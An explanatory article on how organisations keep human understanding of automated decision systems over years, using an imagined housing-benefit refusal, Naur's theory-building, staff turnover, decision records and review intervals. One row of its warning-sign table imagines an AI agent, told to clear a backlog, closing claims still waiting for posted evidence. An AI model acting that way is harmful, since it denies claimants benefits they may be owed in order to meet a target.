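# How organisations keep human understanding of their automated decision systems

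## What does it mean for an organisation to understand its automated decisions?

An automated decision system consists of the software, models, data, rules, suppliers and people that together produce a decision, with or without a human step. Governments and companies use these systems to decide benefit claims, loans and taxes, and for much of their internal business. An organisation understands its system when it can explain how the system reaches decisions, why it works that way, and why it reached a particular decision. The organisation must still be able to explain this years later, when the staff, suppliers and software have changed.

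The definition is deliberately broad. In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, Richardson (2022) argues that "the algorithm", which people tend to blame for a bad decision, is a misnomer, because an algorithm is only a method that a computer could carry out, such as the standard solution to a Rubik's Cube. She was writing for legislators who had struggled to define what they wanted to regulate; a New York City task force had tried to agree on a definition and failed. Her broad definition, which appears in *What's in a Name?*, a survey of such definitions by the American privacy group EPIC, covers any tool, software, process, model or formula that automates, aids or augments a decision. The words "aids" and "augments" extend it to systems that never decide anything alone but give a number to someone who does.

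Canada's federal rules have a similar scope. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers a score, recommendation or summary that an officer sees while deciding, and the technology can be anything from a fixed set of rules to advanced AI. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), an MIT master's thesis, used "computer system" more broadly, to mean the machines and programs together with the people who design, maintain and use them. That broader scope is right for the question here, because the outcome of a case depends in large part on how people use the software, which the code doesn't show.

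### A refusal that nobody can explain

An imaginary city office uses three automated systems to handle housing benefit claims. A fraud-risk model, bought from a supplier, scores every claim from 0 to 100. An officer looks at the score and the file and may ask the claimant for more evidence. A rules engine, a program that applies the scheme's written conditions one after another, then grants or refuses the claim. Finally, a language model drafts the letter. Carney's *The Automated Welfare State* describes real agencies that use risk models to change how they make routine administrative decisions.

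In March the office refuses a tenant's claim. Her score was 71, and the office's procedure is to ask for extra proof of income at 60 or above, so an officer asked for payslips. They arrived by post on day 33, but the rules engine refuses any claim that still has an open request for evidence after 30 days. She reads in the letter that she has not shown her income to be low enough.

Every part of this has a good explanation. The supplier can list the factors that raised her score, such as a recent move and a change in the size of her household. The officer can point to the procedure. The rules engine's log shows which rule fired. The letter is in plain English, and anyone can compare it with the case notes.

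Now suppose that in January the supplier released a new version of the model that scores people who have recently moved about 15 points higher. Under the old version the tenant would have scored 56, so nobody would have asked for payslips and the office would have paid her. The manager who set the threshold of 60 for the old version has since left. The refusal therefore came from the combination of a software release, a threshold and a deadline, and none of the four explanations describes that combination. Worse, the letter gives a reason about her income, which the office never assessed.

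Some testimony suggests that real offices look like this. In *The right to an explanation nobody can give*, Murphy (2026) writes that public-sector AI in the UK passes through so many vendors, subcontractors and integrators that no party can trace the whole path of a decision. His company has evaluated such platforms for five years, and he reports that some operational staff could not trace how the outputs they saw were produced. The company also sells platforms meant to fix the problem, and he gives no counts and names no cases. His account is reason to think the pattern occurs, but it doesn't show how often.

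### Interpreting, explaining and keeping a system legible

People use "understanding" for at least three different things in this area, and an organisation can have one without the others.

Interpreting a model means working out how it turns inputs into outputs in general, while explaining a decision means saying why one case came out as it did. A person can do one without the other. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture, points out that someone may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know the reason for a particular move against Kasparov. Conversely, the housing officer can explain the refusal by pointing to the 30-day rule without knowing how the model arrives at a score.

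Institutional legibility means that someone who was not there can work out from an institution's records what it decided, on whose authority and on what evidence. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes this from interpretability and explainability, and argues that a system can be locally explainable but institutionally illegible. For example, a reviewer may find a persuasive rationale on file but be unable to tell who authorised the action or which data the system was permitted to see. Khipus are the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records. The cords survive, but the institution whose members could read them does not, and Tallam thinks that logs, prompts and version histories can also outlast the institutional knowledge needed to read them.

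The paper puts the condition as a formal test. Let *e* be one decision, treated as an episode that runs across models, tools and people, and let *I* be an institutional reader who comes to it later. Then IC(*I*, *e*) = 1, where IC stands for "interpretive continuity", if and only if that reader can recover seven things from the preserved material without leaning on anyone's unwritten local memory:

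- which episode this was
- who asked for the decision
- the chain of authority behind it
- the limits on what the system could see and do
- the evidence in scope
- the software versions that actually ran
- the outcome that counted

Evidence falls into three further categories: what the system used, what was available but the system did not use, and what it could not access. In the housing case, the payslips from day 33 were available, but the system did not use them. A reviewer who cannot tell whether the payslips were unused or never arrived will misjudge the refusal.

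This measure is crude, since a file with six of the seven items scores the same as an empty one, and Tallam concedes that not every reader has to recover everything equally well. It is also untested, as none of the paper's five stated contributions is an experiment in which reviewers worked through real files. But the definition is precise enough that an organisation can fail it. The housing office, for example, has plenty of explanations but fails on software versions if nobody recorded the January release.

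Legibility also differs from the other two in that it has to last. Someone interprets a model or explains a refusal on a given day, with whatever help is available then. At first, the office can telephone the supplier and may have an explanation in an afternoon. Five years later, the supplier may have a new owner and the officer may have retired, so the same explanation may no longer be possible.

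### Who needs which explanation

Whether a system is comprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it. Rosenberg's example is an airline reservation system, which might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but puzzling to the analysts who try to modify it. She argued that incomprehensibility depends on the context and on the criteria someone applies, and is not inherent in the system.

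The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives advice along these lines. Its *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, which is under review after a change in the law, assigns a part in the explanation to everyone involved within the organisation: the product manager, the developers, the member of staff who uses the model's output, the compliance team and senior management. The person who receives the decision and the external auditor are outside the organisation. The ICO expects some translation between all these people, because most of them would understand little of the reasoning behind a statistical output in its original form. The housing office's needs are roughly as follows.

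| Who | What they need to know | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimant | Why did you refuse me, and what can I correct or contest? | The payslips came three days late, and the office asked for them because of a risk score |
| Caseworker | What does this score tell me about the file on my desk, and when should I set it aside? | What the model measures, and the kinds of household it gets wrong |
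| Manager | Is the system still doing what we set it up to do? | Evidence requests and refusals before and after the January release |
| Engineer | What breaks if I change this? | The threshold of 60 belongs to the old version of the model |
| Auditor or court | Did the office act within its rules that day, on what evidence and on whose authority? | The versions, rules, human steps and approvals in force on the date of the refusal |

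These answers are poor substitutes for one another. A ranking of the model's input factors may help the engineer, but it doesn't tell a tenant whether to send her payslips again. The ICO's guidance concentrates on the person who receives the decision, so it offers little help with the engineer's question. Answering that question requires what the computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of the system, meaning the knowledge in people's heads of what a program does, why it is built that way and how it can safely be changed. According to the ICO, an organisation that buys its system from a supplier still has the primary duty to make sure the system can produce an explanation.

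### Why systems become opaque

The best-known account of why people cannot see into these systems is Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which covers spam filters, fraud detection, credit scoring and other mechanisms that classify or rank people. Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is open to inspection. The third comes from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they must run to be useful, and it can prevent even experts from understanding a system.

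All three problems occur in the housing office. The supplier treats its model as a trade secret, the officers could not read the code even if they had it, and the model may combine more factors than anyone can follow at once. In principle, each problem has its own remedy: disclosure for secrecy, training or translation for illiteracy, and simpler models or better analytical tools for scale.

Time should count as a fourth source. Some of its effect comes through the other three, since new staff are in effect illiterate in the old system, but time can also erase the reason for a rule that everyone can still read. The 30-day rule is one line long, and the city publishes it. Ten years after it was written, quite possibly nobody in the building knows why the figure is 30, whether it allowed for postal delays, or what else depends on it. If nobody recorded the reason and the rule's author has gone,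 disclosure, training and simplification won't recover it.

The worry about time is older than machine learning. People usually cite chapter 9, "Incomprehensible Programs", of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had earlier written the conversational program ELIZA. In the book's introduction, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he wrote that people who rely on autonomous machines must explain to themselves what the machines do, and even how they do it, if that reliance is to be based on something better than despair or blind faith.

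Weizenbaum (1972) made the argument four years before the book, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. He contrasted Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, with many of the programs that governments and armies relied on. Mathlab was based on explicit theory, so unless it contained a programming error, a user who disputed one of its results was disputing mathematics. The other programs had no such theory, and programmers had put together various techniques until they worked. Teams built these programs over many years, and by the time they came into use, most of the original programmers had left or moved on to other work. At that point, no single person or small team could understand the programs' inner workings.

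Weizenbaum concluded that decisions now rested on rules and criteria that no one knew explicitly, and that these rules had become immune to change, because a substantial modification to a system nobody understands will very likely stop it working. He thought responsibility was lost too. A reader can disagree with a text by imagining its author and judging the author's values, but these systems had, in his words, "in a very real sense no authors".

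His evidence was thin. He named target-selection systems in Vietnam, war games at the Pentagon and the operating systems of large computers, and documented none of them in any detail. "Immune to change" also claims more than he showed. The mechanism is convincing all the same, since it needs nothing more unusual than a long project and ordinary staff turnover. The housing office meets both conditions. (Whether anyone needs to understand a system that works well is a further question, which Weizenbaum took as settled.)

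### Understanding that no one person holds

Weizenbaum's standard is that a single person or a small team should understand the system. The housing office failed to meet this standard on the day it opened. The supplier's data scientists knew how the model worked but had never read the benefit rules. The lawyer who drafted the 30-day rule had never heard of the model. The officers knew which kinds of claimant tend to answer letters late, but nobody had asked them. Nothing had gone wrong yet. Knowledge is divided like this in any organisation that divides its work, and most of the time it does no harm.

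An organisation can lose its understanding of a system even if nobody ever understood the whole. Different people always knew different parts, and the organisation loses the ability to put those parts together. A fair test is therefore whether it can still answer a particular person's question about a particular decision. For example, a competent colleague who never worked on the system could be given a refusal from three years ago and asked to trace it from the letter back to the January release.

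She also has to reach the answer while it is still useful, which for the tenant means before her time to appeal runs out. Weizenbaum quoted a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that human criticism of machines may be ineffective until long after it is relevant.

The hard part is deciding what help the colleague may have. Tallam's test excludes unwritten memory, which seems right for a decision that a court may examine in ten years. It is too strict for the daily work of running and changing a system, where asking someone who knows is quick and often more reliable than checking the file. But an office that counts staff memory as part of its understanding has to allow for staff leaving. If only one officer remembers that the threshold of 60 belonged to the old model, the office can explain the refusal today but not after she retires.

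## How does an organisation lose that understanding?

Departures, such as that officer's retirement, are the most obvious cause of lost understanding, but an office can also lose it while everyone stays, if the system changes and the staff don't learn how it now works. How much understanding is lost when someone leaves depends on how much of it they could have written down, and Peter Naur gave the best-known answer to that question.

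### Why the program text is not enough

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain, justify and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say which part of the world each part of the program deals with, why it is built that way and how best to change it. Naur held that all of this goes beyond what the documentation contains.

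Naur argued that to change a program well, a programmer has to see which of its existing facilities the new demand resembles. He thought that people recognise such similarities as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria that anyone could list, so no document could contain them.

He described two cases. In the first, one group had written a compiler (a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine), and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, extensive design notes and the first group's advice. It still proposed patches several times that would have ruined the design, although the notes discussed at length the facilities that made those patches unnecessary. The first group spotted the mistakes at once. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help.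 After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

The second case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage, and they could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites, who relied on documentation, regularly ran into problems that the first group solved easily.

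Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may go on running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. The housing office's rules engine could be dead in this sense for years while still paying and refusing claims every day. Naur called it "strictly impossible" for a new team to revive the theory from documents alone, and advised the team to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh. A benefits office can only partly follow this advice, since it must still answer for decisions that the old program made.

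"Strictly impossible" is stronger than his evidence, which shows that good documents can fail motivated readers, not that they always do. He also allowed that a costly revival may produce a theory different from the original, which would be good enough for many purposes. The colleague who traces the tenant's refusal needs to know far less than the engine's programmers did. His argument is most convincing for people who have to change a system, so an office could pass Tallam's test on every past decision and still be unable to change the 30-day rule safely.

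### How quickly the holders leave

If the theory is in people's heads, it matters how many heads there are. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that four people each hold the whole theory of the housing office's system. Each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, their departures are independent, and nobody hands anything over. A given person is still there after *t* years with probability 0.85^*t*, so the chance that none of the four remains is

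(1 − 0.85^*t*)^4

This comes to about 10% after five years and 42% after ten. The table shows how the result moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Theory lost after 5 years | Theory lost after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four holders, no handover | 10% | 42% |
| One newcomer learns everything at the start | 5% | 33% |
| One newcomer learns everything at the end of year 5, if anyone is left to teach | 10% | 27% |
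| No handover, and each year a 5% chance that all four go at once | 30% | 65% |
| No handover, and each person holds a different, necessary part | 96% | over 99% |

One successful handover in year five cuts the ten-year risk by about a third. This is more than a handover on the first day does, because by year ten the newcomer has had only five years to leave. Waiting longer soon stops helping, because by the end of year nine there is a 35% chance that nobody is left to teach the newcomer. The fourth row represents a reorganisation or a change of contractor. The last row is closest to the housing office, whose knowledge was divided in this way from the start, and it implies a 48% chance of losing part of that knowledge within the first year.

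Figures exist for open-source software, where the history of every file is public. Programmers call the smallest number of people whose loss would put a project in serious trouble its truck factor, after the idea that a truck might hit them. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They identified each file's main authors with a formula in which creating the file counted for about as much as seven later changes, and other people's changes counted against an author. They then removed authors one at a time, starting with the one who had the most files, until those left covered less than half of the files. The truck factor was one in 34% of the projects, two in another 31%, and 57 for the Linux operating system.

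Writing a file is only a proxy for understanding it, so the researchers asked the developers whether losing these people would cause trouble. In the 62 projects with usable answers, developers of 24 agreed, those of six agreed in part, and those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. One respondent remarked that even the author of old enough code has to approach it as if new to it, which suggests that people can lose their understanding without leaving.

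A larger study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), found that 315 of 1,932 projects (16%) had at some point lost all their key developers. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because new developers took over, and 86% of the survivors needed only one newcomer. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites an earlier study of 18 projects that put the chance that someone who leaves will return at between 35% and 55%.

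This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Naur, but "survival" here means that a new person became a main author of the files, which they could do without recovering the old design. Most of the newcomers also used the software themselves and could read all of its code, whereas no outsider is going to take over a city's benefit rules.

### What changes while the staff stay

The housing office no longer knows why it has a 30-day rule because nobody wrote down the reason. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) advises teams to record their reasons when they make a decision, since recovering them later can be difficult and sometimes impossible.

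Emergency patches make this worse. Suppose that during a postal strike an engineer makes the rules engine ignore the deadline for six postcodes, and the exception stays after the strike ends. Two years later it looks like policy, and a new engineer has to guess whether some law requires it. On Naur's account, patches pile up because programmers can usually produce the same behaviour in many ways, all correct, and only someone who holds the theory can tell which fit the design. Old code can also be dangerous. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

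Documents become outdated as the system changes. *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) describes one of Amazon's service incidents of March 2026, in which, by Amazon's own account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An outdated page does little harm among colleagues who know it is outdated, but that knowledge is part of the theory, and a tool that has only the page lacks it.

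Machine learning adds a further difficulty, which Sculley and colleagues at Google called entanglement. If a model combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the distribution of *x*₁ changes, retraining may change the weight the model gives to every other input. Adding or removing an input may do the same. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The same thing happens between systems when one team builds on another team's model without telling anyone. Any change to the first model, even an improvement, can then disrupt the second system. In one of their examples, a model has adjusted to an input that was always slightly wrong, so correcting the input without notice can disrupt the model.

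The January release in the housing office fits this pattern. The new scores may well be more accurate, but the threshold was still the one set for the old scores. Sculley and colleagues also estimate that a mature system may be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of the model. If so, a supplier who explains only the model leaves most of the system unexplained.

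Automation can also remove the cases that staff used to learn from. In the housing office, new officers used to start with simple claims, and after a few hundred they knew what an ordinary household's papers look like. Now the engine settles the simple claims, and a newcomer's first file is one the engine could not handle. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how an organisation can get into this position without noticing. Managers see plausible output from an AI system and infer that it has replaced the underlying ability, so they hire fewer beginners. The inference looks right until the experienced staff leave, because they still catch the errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point in 1983 about automated plants, whose former manual operators had skills that later generations could not be expected to have. The loss here is more specific than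 a loss of skill, since a skilled officer may never have seen how this system treats a normal claim.

The evidence is uneven. Researchers have counted departures and concentrated authorship across many open-source software projects, but not in public offices. The evidence on patches and stale documents comes from individual cases. The evidence on entanglement comes from the experience of engineers at one company and doesn't include a count of how often it causes harm. Rohde's paper synthesises other people's research and does not measure the loss of instructive cases.

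### Three debts that feed one another

Storey's paper combines most of these mechanisms in one model. It starts with a student team she taught. By week eight, the team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

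Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt by where each one lies. Technical debt is in the code and makes the system harder to change. Cognitive debt is in people, and she defined it in an earlier blog post as the accumulated gap between a system's evolving structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works. Intent debt is in documents, tests and other records that omit the system's goals, limits and reasons or leave them out of date.

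The debts reinforce one another. If nobody recorded what a system is for, newcomers cannot form an accurate picture of it, and people without an accurate picture cannot write down its purpose for others. They also make worse changes to the code, and messy code is harder to understand. In the housing office, an engineer who doesn't know why the deadline is 30 days will leave the rule alone and add an exception beside it. Her successor then has to work out the reasons for both the rule and the exception. Neither of them could learn the reason for the deadline by tidying the code. Storey suspects that AI tools will reduce technical debt but increase the other two, because they write code faster than a team can understand it. Experiments on AI-written code have begun to test this.

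She lists warning signs for cognitive and intent debt. The examples in the last column are imaginary.

| Debt | Warning sign | In the housing office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive | Staff are reluctant to change the system | Nobody will touch the 30-day rule |
| Cognitive | Changes have unexpected results | A new form alters who gets a request for payslips |
| Cognitive | Newcomers are slow to learn the system | The manual gives the threshold of 60 but no reason for it |
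| Cognitive | People lose track of who knows what | Officers ask a chatbot about the score because they don't know whom to ask |
| Cognitive | Very few people understand the system | One officer remembers the old model |
| Intent | Behaviour drifts from what those in charge believe | The office questions recent movers far more often than the manager thinks |
| Intent | AI agents struggle to make sensible changes | An agent told to clear the backlog closes claims that are waiting for the post |
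| Intent | Staff forget limits that only a few people knew | Nobody recalls that the deadline had to allow for slow post |

An office could use this list now, but each sign has other possible causes. Reluctance to change a benefit rule may be ordinary prudence. Several of the signs also appear only when somebody tries to change something, so an office that leaves its system alone can build up a large cognitive debt and see few of the signs. Storey's evidence is the student team and reports from programmers who recognise the experience, and when she first posted about cognitive debt, how to measure it was still an open question. Some readers objected that the problem is just poor engineering discipline. She agreed in principle, but replied that AI makes new structure so easy to add that even disciplined teams have to hold back deliberately.

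Ginac offers a rival concept, epistemological debt, which is the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. He thinks it grows in two ways. In non-construction, maintainers who never had a theory of the system accept changes from an AI tool without forming one. In divergence, maintainers have a good theory, but it goes out of date as the system changes. His invented example of divergence is an engineer who designed the retry logic of a payment service and then approves six months of AI-written changes. When customers start to see duplicate charges, she goes straight to the place where the fault would have been in the system she built.

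While one officer still remembers that 60 belonged to the old model, Storey would see a warning sign, but Ginac would see no debt on that point because somebody can explain it. Storey's concept therefore gives earlier warning. Ginac's has the advantage of yielding a testable prediction. Among otherwise similar organisations, those that rely more on AI should take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures, though no longer to notice them. He has not run the study, and he doesn't say how to count "behaviour" so that a share of it can be calculated.

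Storey and Ginac also disagree about how to restore lost understanding. Naur's advice was to write the program again, which AI has made easy. Storey suggests that a team could rebuild its understanding by having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or design elements. Ginac thinks regenerating the code makes matters worse, because people gained their theory of the program by working out the solution, which the tool now does for them. He is surely right about a team that merely accepts the new version. A team that has to choose the tests might learn something, but neither author has evidence on this.

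### Fogbank

In a well-known case from outside software, the US government forgot how to make Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads. It decided in the early 1990s to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the plant, but later needed the material again to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for the US Congress, problems with Fogbank cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment programme by at least a year.

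Sources disagree about how much the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible, had forgotten. The auditors wrote that it had lost the knowledge because it kept few records in the 1980s and almost all the expert staff had left. The agency quoted that sentence and denied it in its published answers (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). It said it had not lost the recipe, though retirements had complicated the work. But a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory was titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", and TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that it described an almost complete loss of institutional knowledge.

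Lost knowledge does not explain all of the extra cost. The agency knew that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank, so it planned to build the new plant early, practise in a pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But it opened the new plant about a year late, did not use the pilot plant as intended and left the substitute until a late stage. GAO thought that the agency might have avoided the delay and the extra cost by following its plan. By 2009 the agency was making Fogbank again, and it described the new material as at least as good as the old.

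*Curating the Stockpile*, a note by the campaign group NukeWatch, which took the episode as proof that such losses are repairable, sums up the Los Alamos article in the phrase "It's the impurity, stupid!" Nobody adds an impurity on purpose, so nobody has a reason to list it in a recipe. As people usually tell the story, the first makers did not know that their impurity mattered. If that is right, even a complete record of what they knew would have left it out, and a new plant could have followed the recipe exactly, with cleaner ingredients, and failed.

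A decision system can depend on an accident in the same way. The old fraud model might have worked well with a threshold of 60 only because the city's address records arrived a month late, so its inputs never included the most recent moves. Someone then speeds up the records, and the scores go wrong. Nobody recorded the delay, because nobody knew that it mattered. The office could find the cause only if it had also kept some of the old inputs and scores, with their dates, to compare with the new ones.

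## Which records let someone explain a decision years later?

Old scores would help the office only if someone could link them to the model that produced them and the claims they affected. Organisations keep four main kinds of record about their decision systems, often in different places: descriptions of models or datasets, statements of reasons, version histories, and records of individual decisions.

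### Four kinds of record

A model card describes a machine-learning model's intended use, performance, limitations and ethical risks. A datasheet does something similar for a dataset, including how people collect and maintain it. AI companies also publish system cards, longer documents about a whole product and the tests they ran on it. All three describe a model, dataset or product in general, rather than individual decisions. Sarker (2026) points out in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* that model cards and datasheets do not fully cover what happens later, such as the decisions people make with a model and the cases in which they overrule it.

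Programmers write down their reasons in architecture decision records, short dated notes that each cover one choice. A note states the problem, the options, the choice and the consequences the team expects. A team that changes its mind writes a new note and marks the old one as superseded, so later readers can still see what the team believed at the time. The format also works outside software, and it directly remedies what Storey called intent debt. The manager who set the threshold of 60 could have written: "At 60, version 3 of the model sends officers about 40 files a week, which is all they can check. Set this again if the supplier changes the model." If whoever installed the January release had read that note, the tenant might well have received her benefit.

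A version history lists what changed, when, and who changed it. The tools programmers use to share code keep one automatically, but a decision system has many other parts that change. In the housing office, these include the supplier's model, a threshold on a settings page, the instructions for the language model and the officers' manual. If one of these parts has no history, nobody can establish later which version was in force on a given day.

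A log is a list of events that a program writes as it runs, while a decision record brings together the facts about one case.

| Kind of record | What the housing office could learn from it | What it could not learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the model | Which kinds of household the model tends to misjudge | Whether it misjudged this tenant |
| Statement of reasons | Why the manager chose 60, and for which version | Whether anyone set it again after January |
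| Version history | That the supplier replaced the model in January | Which claims the new version affected |
| Decision record or log | What score the tenant got and what happened next | Whether 60 was a sensible threshold |

Someone needs all four to explain the refusal fully, so the decision record should link to the version that ran, the version to the note about the threshold, and the note to the description of the model. Tallam similarly asks that a reviewer be able to trace a model's output back to the software that ran, the decision that output belonged to and the people who delegated the task.

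### A log that explains nothing

Suppose that an auditor opens the tenant's case five years later and finds these lines, written by five different programs:

```
02-05 02:14  risk      household=H-20871  score=71
02-06 10:32  casework  user=u118  claim=C-5530  request_doc=7
03-11 09:05  scanner   batch=0311-2  item=46  pages=3
03-12 01:00  rules     claim=C-5530  rule=R14  result=REFUSE
03-12 01:06  letters   job=88214  template=INC-2  status=SENT
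```

All five lines are accurate, and the office has also kept the model, the rules and all the scanned pages. The auditor still can't tell that household H-20871 made claim C-5530, that document 7 means payslips, or that item 46 in the scanner's batch is the tenant's. Any officer could have explained them in a minute in the week of the refusal. As in Tallam's khipu problem, the office has kept the lines but lost the knowledge of how to read them.

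She distinguishes three conditions that the auditor might meet, and recommends a different response to each.

When evidence is missing, the reader can identify what is missing. The log doesn't show which version of the model produced the score of 71, but the auditor knows she needs a version number, and the supplier may still have the release dates. The right response is to recover the fact or, if that isn't possible, to claim less.

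Evidence is ambiguous when it is on file but people can reasonably disagree about what it means. The officer had a score and an application form in front of her when she asked for payslips, and either could have been her reason. Tallam would send such a case to review or appeal, or record the disagreement.

Evidence is structurally unreadable when nothing shows which events belong to the same decision, so the reader doesn't know what fact would settle the matter. The scanner's line, for example, could refer to the tenant's payslips or a stranger's birth certificate, and the auditor has no reason to look at it. In such cases, Tallam wants the organisation to stop treating the outcome as settled, and to block the action, narrow the system's permissions or order a fuller review. For a refusal already five years old, the nearest equivalent is to reopen the claim instead of defending the refusal.

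This distinction is useful because storing more data, the natural response to a bad file, helps only when evidence is missing. Another thousand lines like these would make the auditor's work harder. But if she finds a table that matches households to claims and scanned items, the unreadable file becomes a readable one with a gap or two. Whether a file is readable therefore depends on who is reading it and what else they have, and an office can find out only by asking an outsider to try. Tallam, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, did not test this distinction on real files either.

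### The same refusal as a linked record

A decision record could hold the same facts in this form:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Refusal of claim C-5530, household H-20871, on 12 March; letter 88214 |
| Who acted | The tenant applied, officer u118 asked for payslips, and the rules engine refused; no officer checked the refusal |
| Authority | Rule R14 (30 days) of the published scheme; threshold of 60, which the benefits manager approved for version 3 of the risk model |
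| Limits | The engine may refuse claims without an officer; it cannot read scanned pages |
| Versions that ran | Risk model 4, rule set 212, letter template INC-2 |
| Evidence used | Application form, score of 71, request for payslips still open on day 30 |
| Available but not used | Payslips, which arrived on 11 March (batch 0311-2, item 46) |
| Out of reach | The tenant's tax records |
| Officer's reason for the request | Score of 60 or above |
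| Outcome | Refusal for late evidence; nobody assessed her income |

The auditor can now see that the manager approved the threshold for version 3, but that version 4 ran. She can also see that the payslips were in the building the day before the refusal and that the letter gave the wrong reason.

Most of these rows follow Tallam's list of what a later reader must recover. Sarker, an independent researcher, proposes a similar record called Decision Memory. Its eleven fields cover the case and its inputs, the model's recommendation, the final decision, the action taken, the observed outcome, the reason for any override, the sources, the legal authority, the versions of the model, prompt and policy, the responsible people, and the dates. Sarker's list improves on Tallam's by including what happened after the decision, such as whether the tenant won an appeal. But it has no field for evidence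 that the system had and did not use, so the record could omit the payslips. An office would do well to combine the two lists. Neither author has tried such a record in a working organisation. Sarker ran simulations of other parts of his framework on invented decisions, and he describes the whole framework as conceptual.

An office that can't keep a record this full for every claim should start with the cases that go wrong. Tallam observes that systems are usually easiest to read when everything goes to plan, while refusals, overrides, missing evidence and handovers between programs are scattered across logs as exceptions. She thinks the exceptions should be easier to read than the routine cases, because they are the ones people later dispute. A claim granted in full might need only a few lines, although a grant to the wrong person can also lead to an investigation.

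Tallam would also stop the system from acting when it cannot keep enough of the record. In the housing office, the rules engine could hold back any refusal where the version of the threshold that ran was not the approved one. This check needs one line of code and two facts the office already has, and it would have exposed the January problem at the first refusal. Applying it to payments as well would be a mistake, because a tenant may lose her home if a payment is delayed, while delaying a refusal takes only a little of the office's time. Tallam accepts that some actions can go ahead with an incomplete record.

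Even this record doesn't show that the tenant would have scored 56 under version 3. To check, the office would have to run the old model on her old data, which it can't do if the supplier has withdrawn the model. The record also doesn't contain the reason for the 30-day limit, which belongs in a note about the rule and not in thousands of case files.

A full record is also a risk because it gathers a tenant's finances, household and dealings with the state in one place. Sarker warns that such a store can leak confidential data or become a source of bias. For example, a future model trained on the office's old refusals might count moving house against people. The office has to limit who can open the records and how long it keeps them, within any periods the law sets.

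### Keeping descriptions up to date

A decision record describes a past event, so later changes to the system don't make it false. Manuals and model cards go out of date because they describe a system that keeps changing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the officers' manual makes 20 statements about the system and that each has a 10% chance of becoming false in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are still true is 0.9^20, or about 12%, after one year, and about 1.5% after two. On average, about 16 will still be true after two years, but a newcomer has no way to tell which ones.

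Sarker offers a formula for how often to review a source. He devised it for collections of legal rules, but an office could apply it to its own documents. The interval between reviews is

*T* = *k* / (*V* + *ε*), where *V* = *λ* × *M* × *D* × *U*

Here *λ* is how often the source changes in ways that matter, *M* is how much those changes matter, *D* is how much else depends on the source, and *U* is how uncertain its meaning is. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero.

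This example uses *k* = 1 and *ε* = 0.05, with time in years. If the supplier changes the risk model four times a year and the other three factors are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, *V* is about 2, so the office should review its description of the model about every six months. If the 30-day rule changes once in ten years and the other three factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the interval is more than 13 years.

The formula is flawed because it multiplies the factors. If a source's meaning is perfectly clear, *U* is zero, and the office would wait 20 years to review it even if it changed every three months. Sarker also gives no measured values, and says organisations should calibrate the formula against their own record of missed updates and false alarms.

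A simpler rule is to review a description whenever the thing it describes changes. An office with good version histories can trigger these reviews automatically. The rule would have prompted a review after the January release, but not after address records became faster, because nobody would have changed the model or the threshold. An office therefore also needs some scheduled reviews.

### What US bank regulators ask for

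The clearest official standard for such documents is the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. It told American banks to document their models in enough detail for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. Tallam similarly asks designers to plan for future outsiders, such as a new team, a customer or a court.

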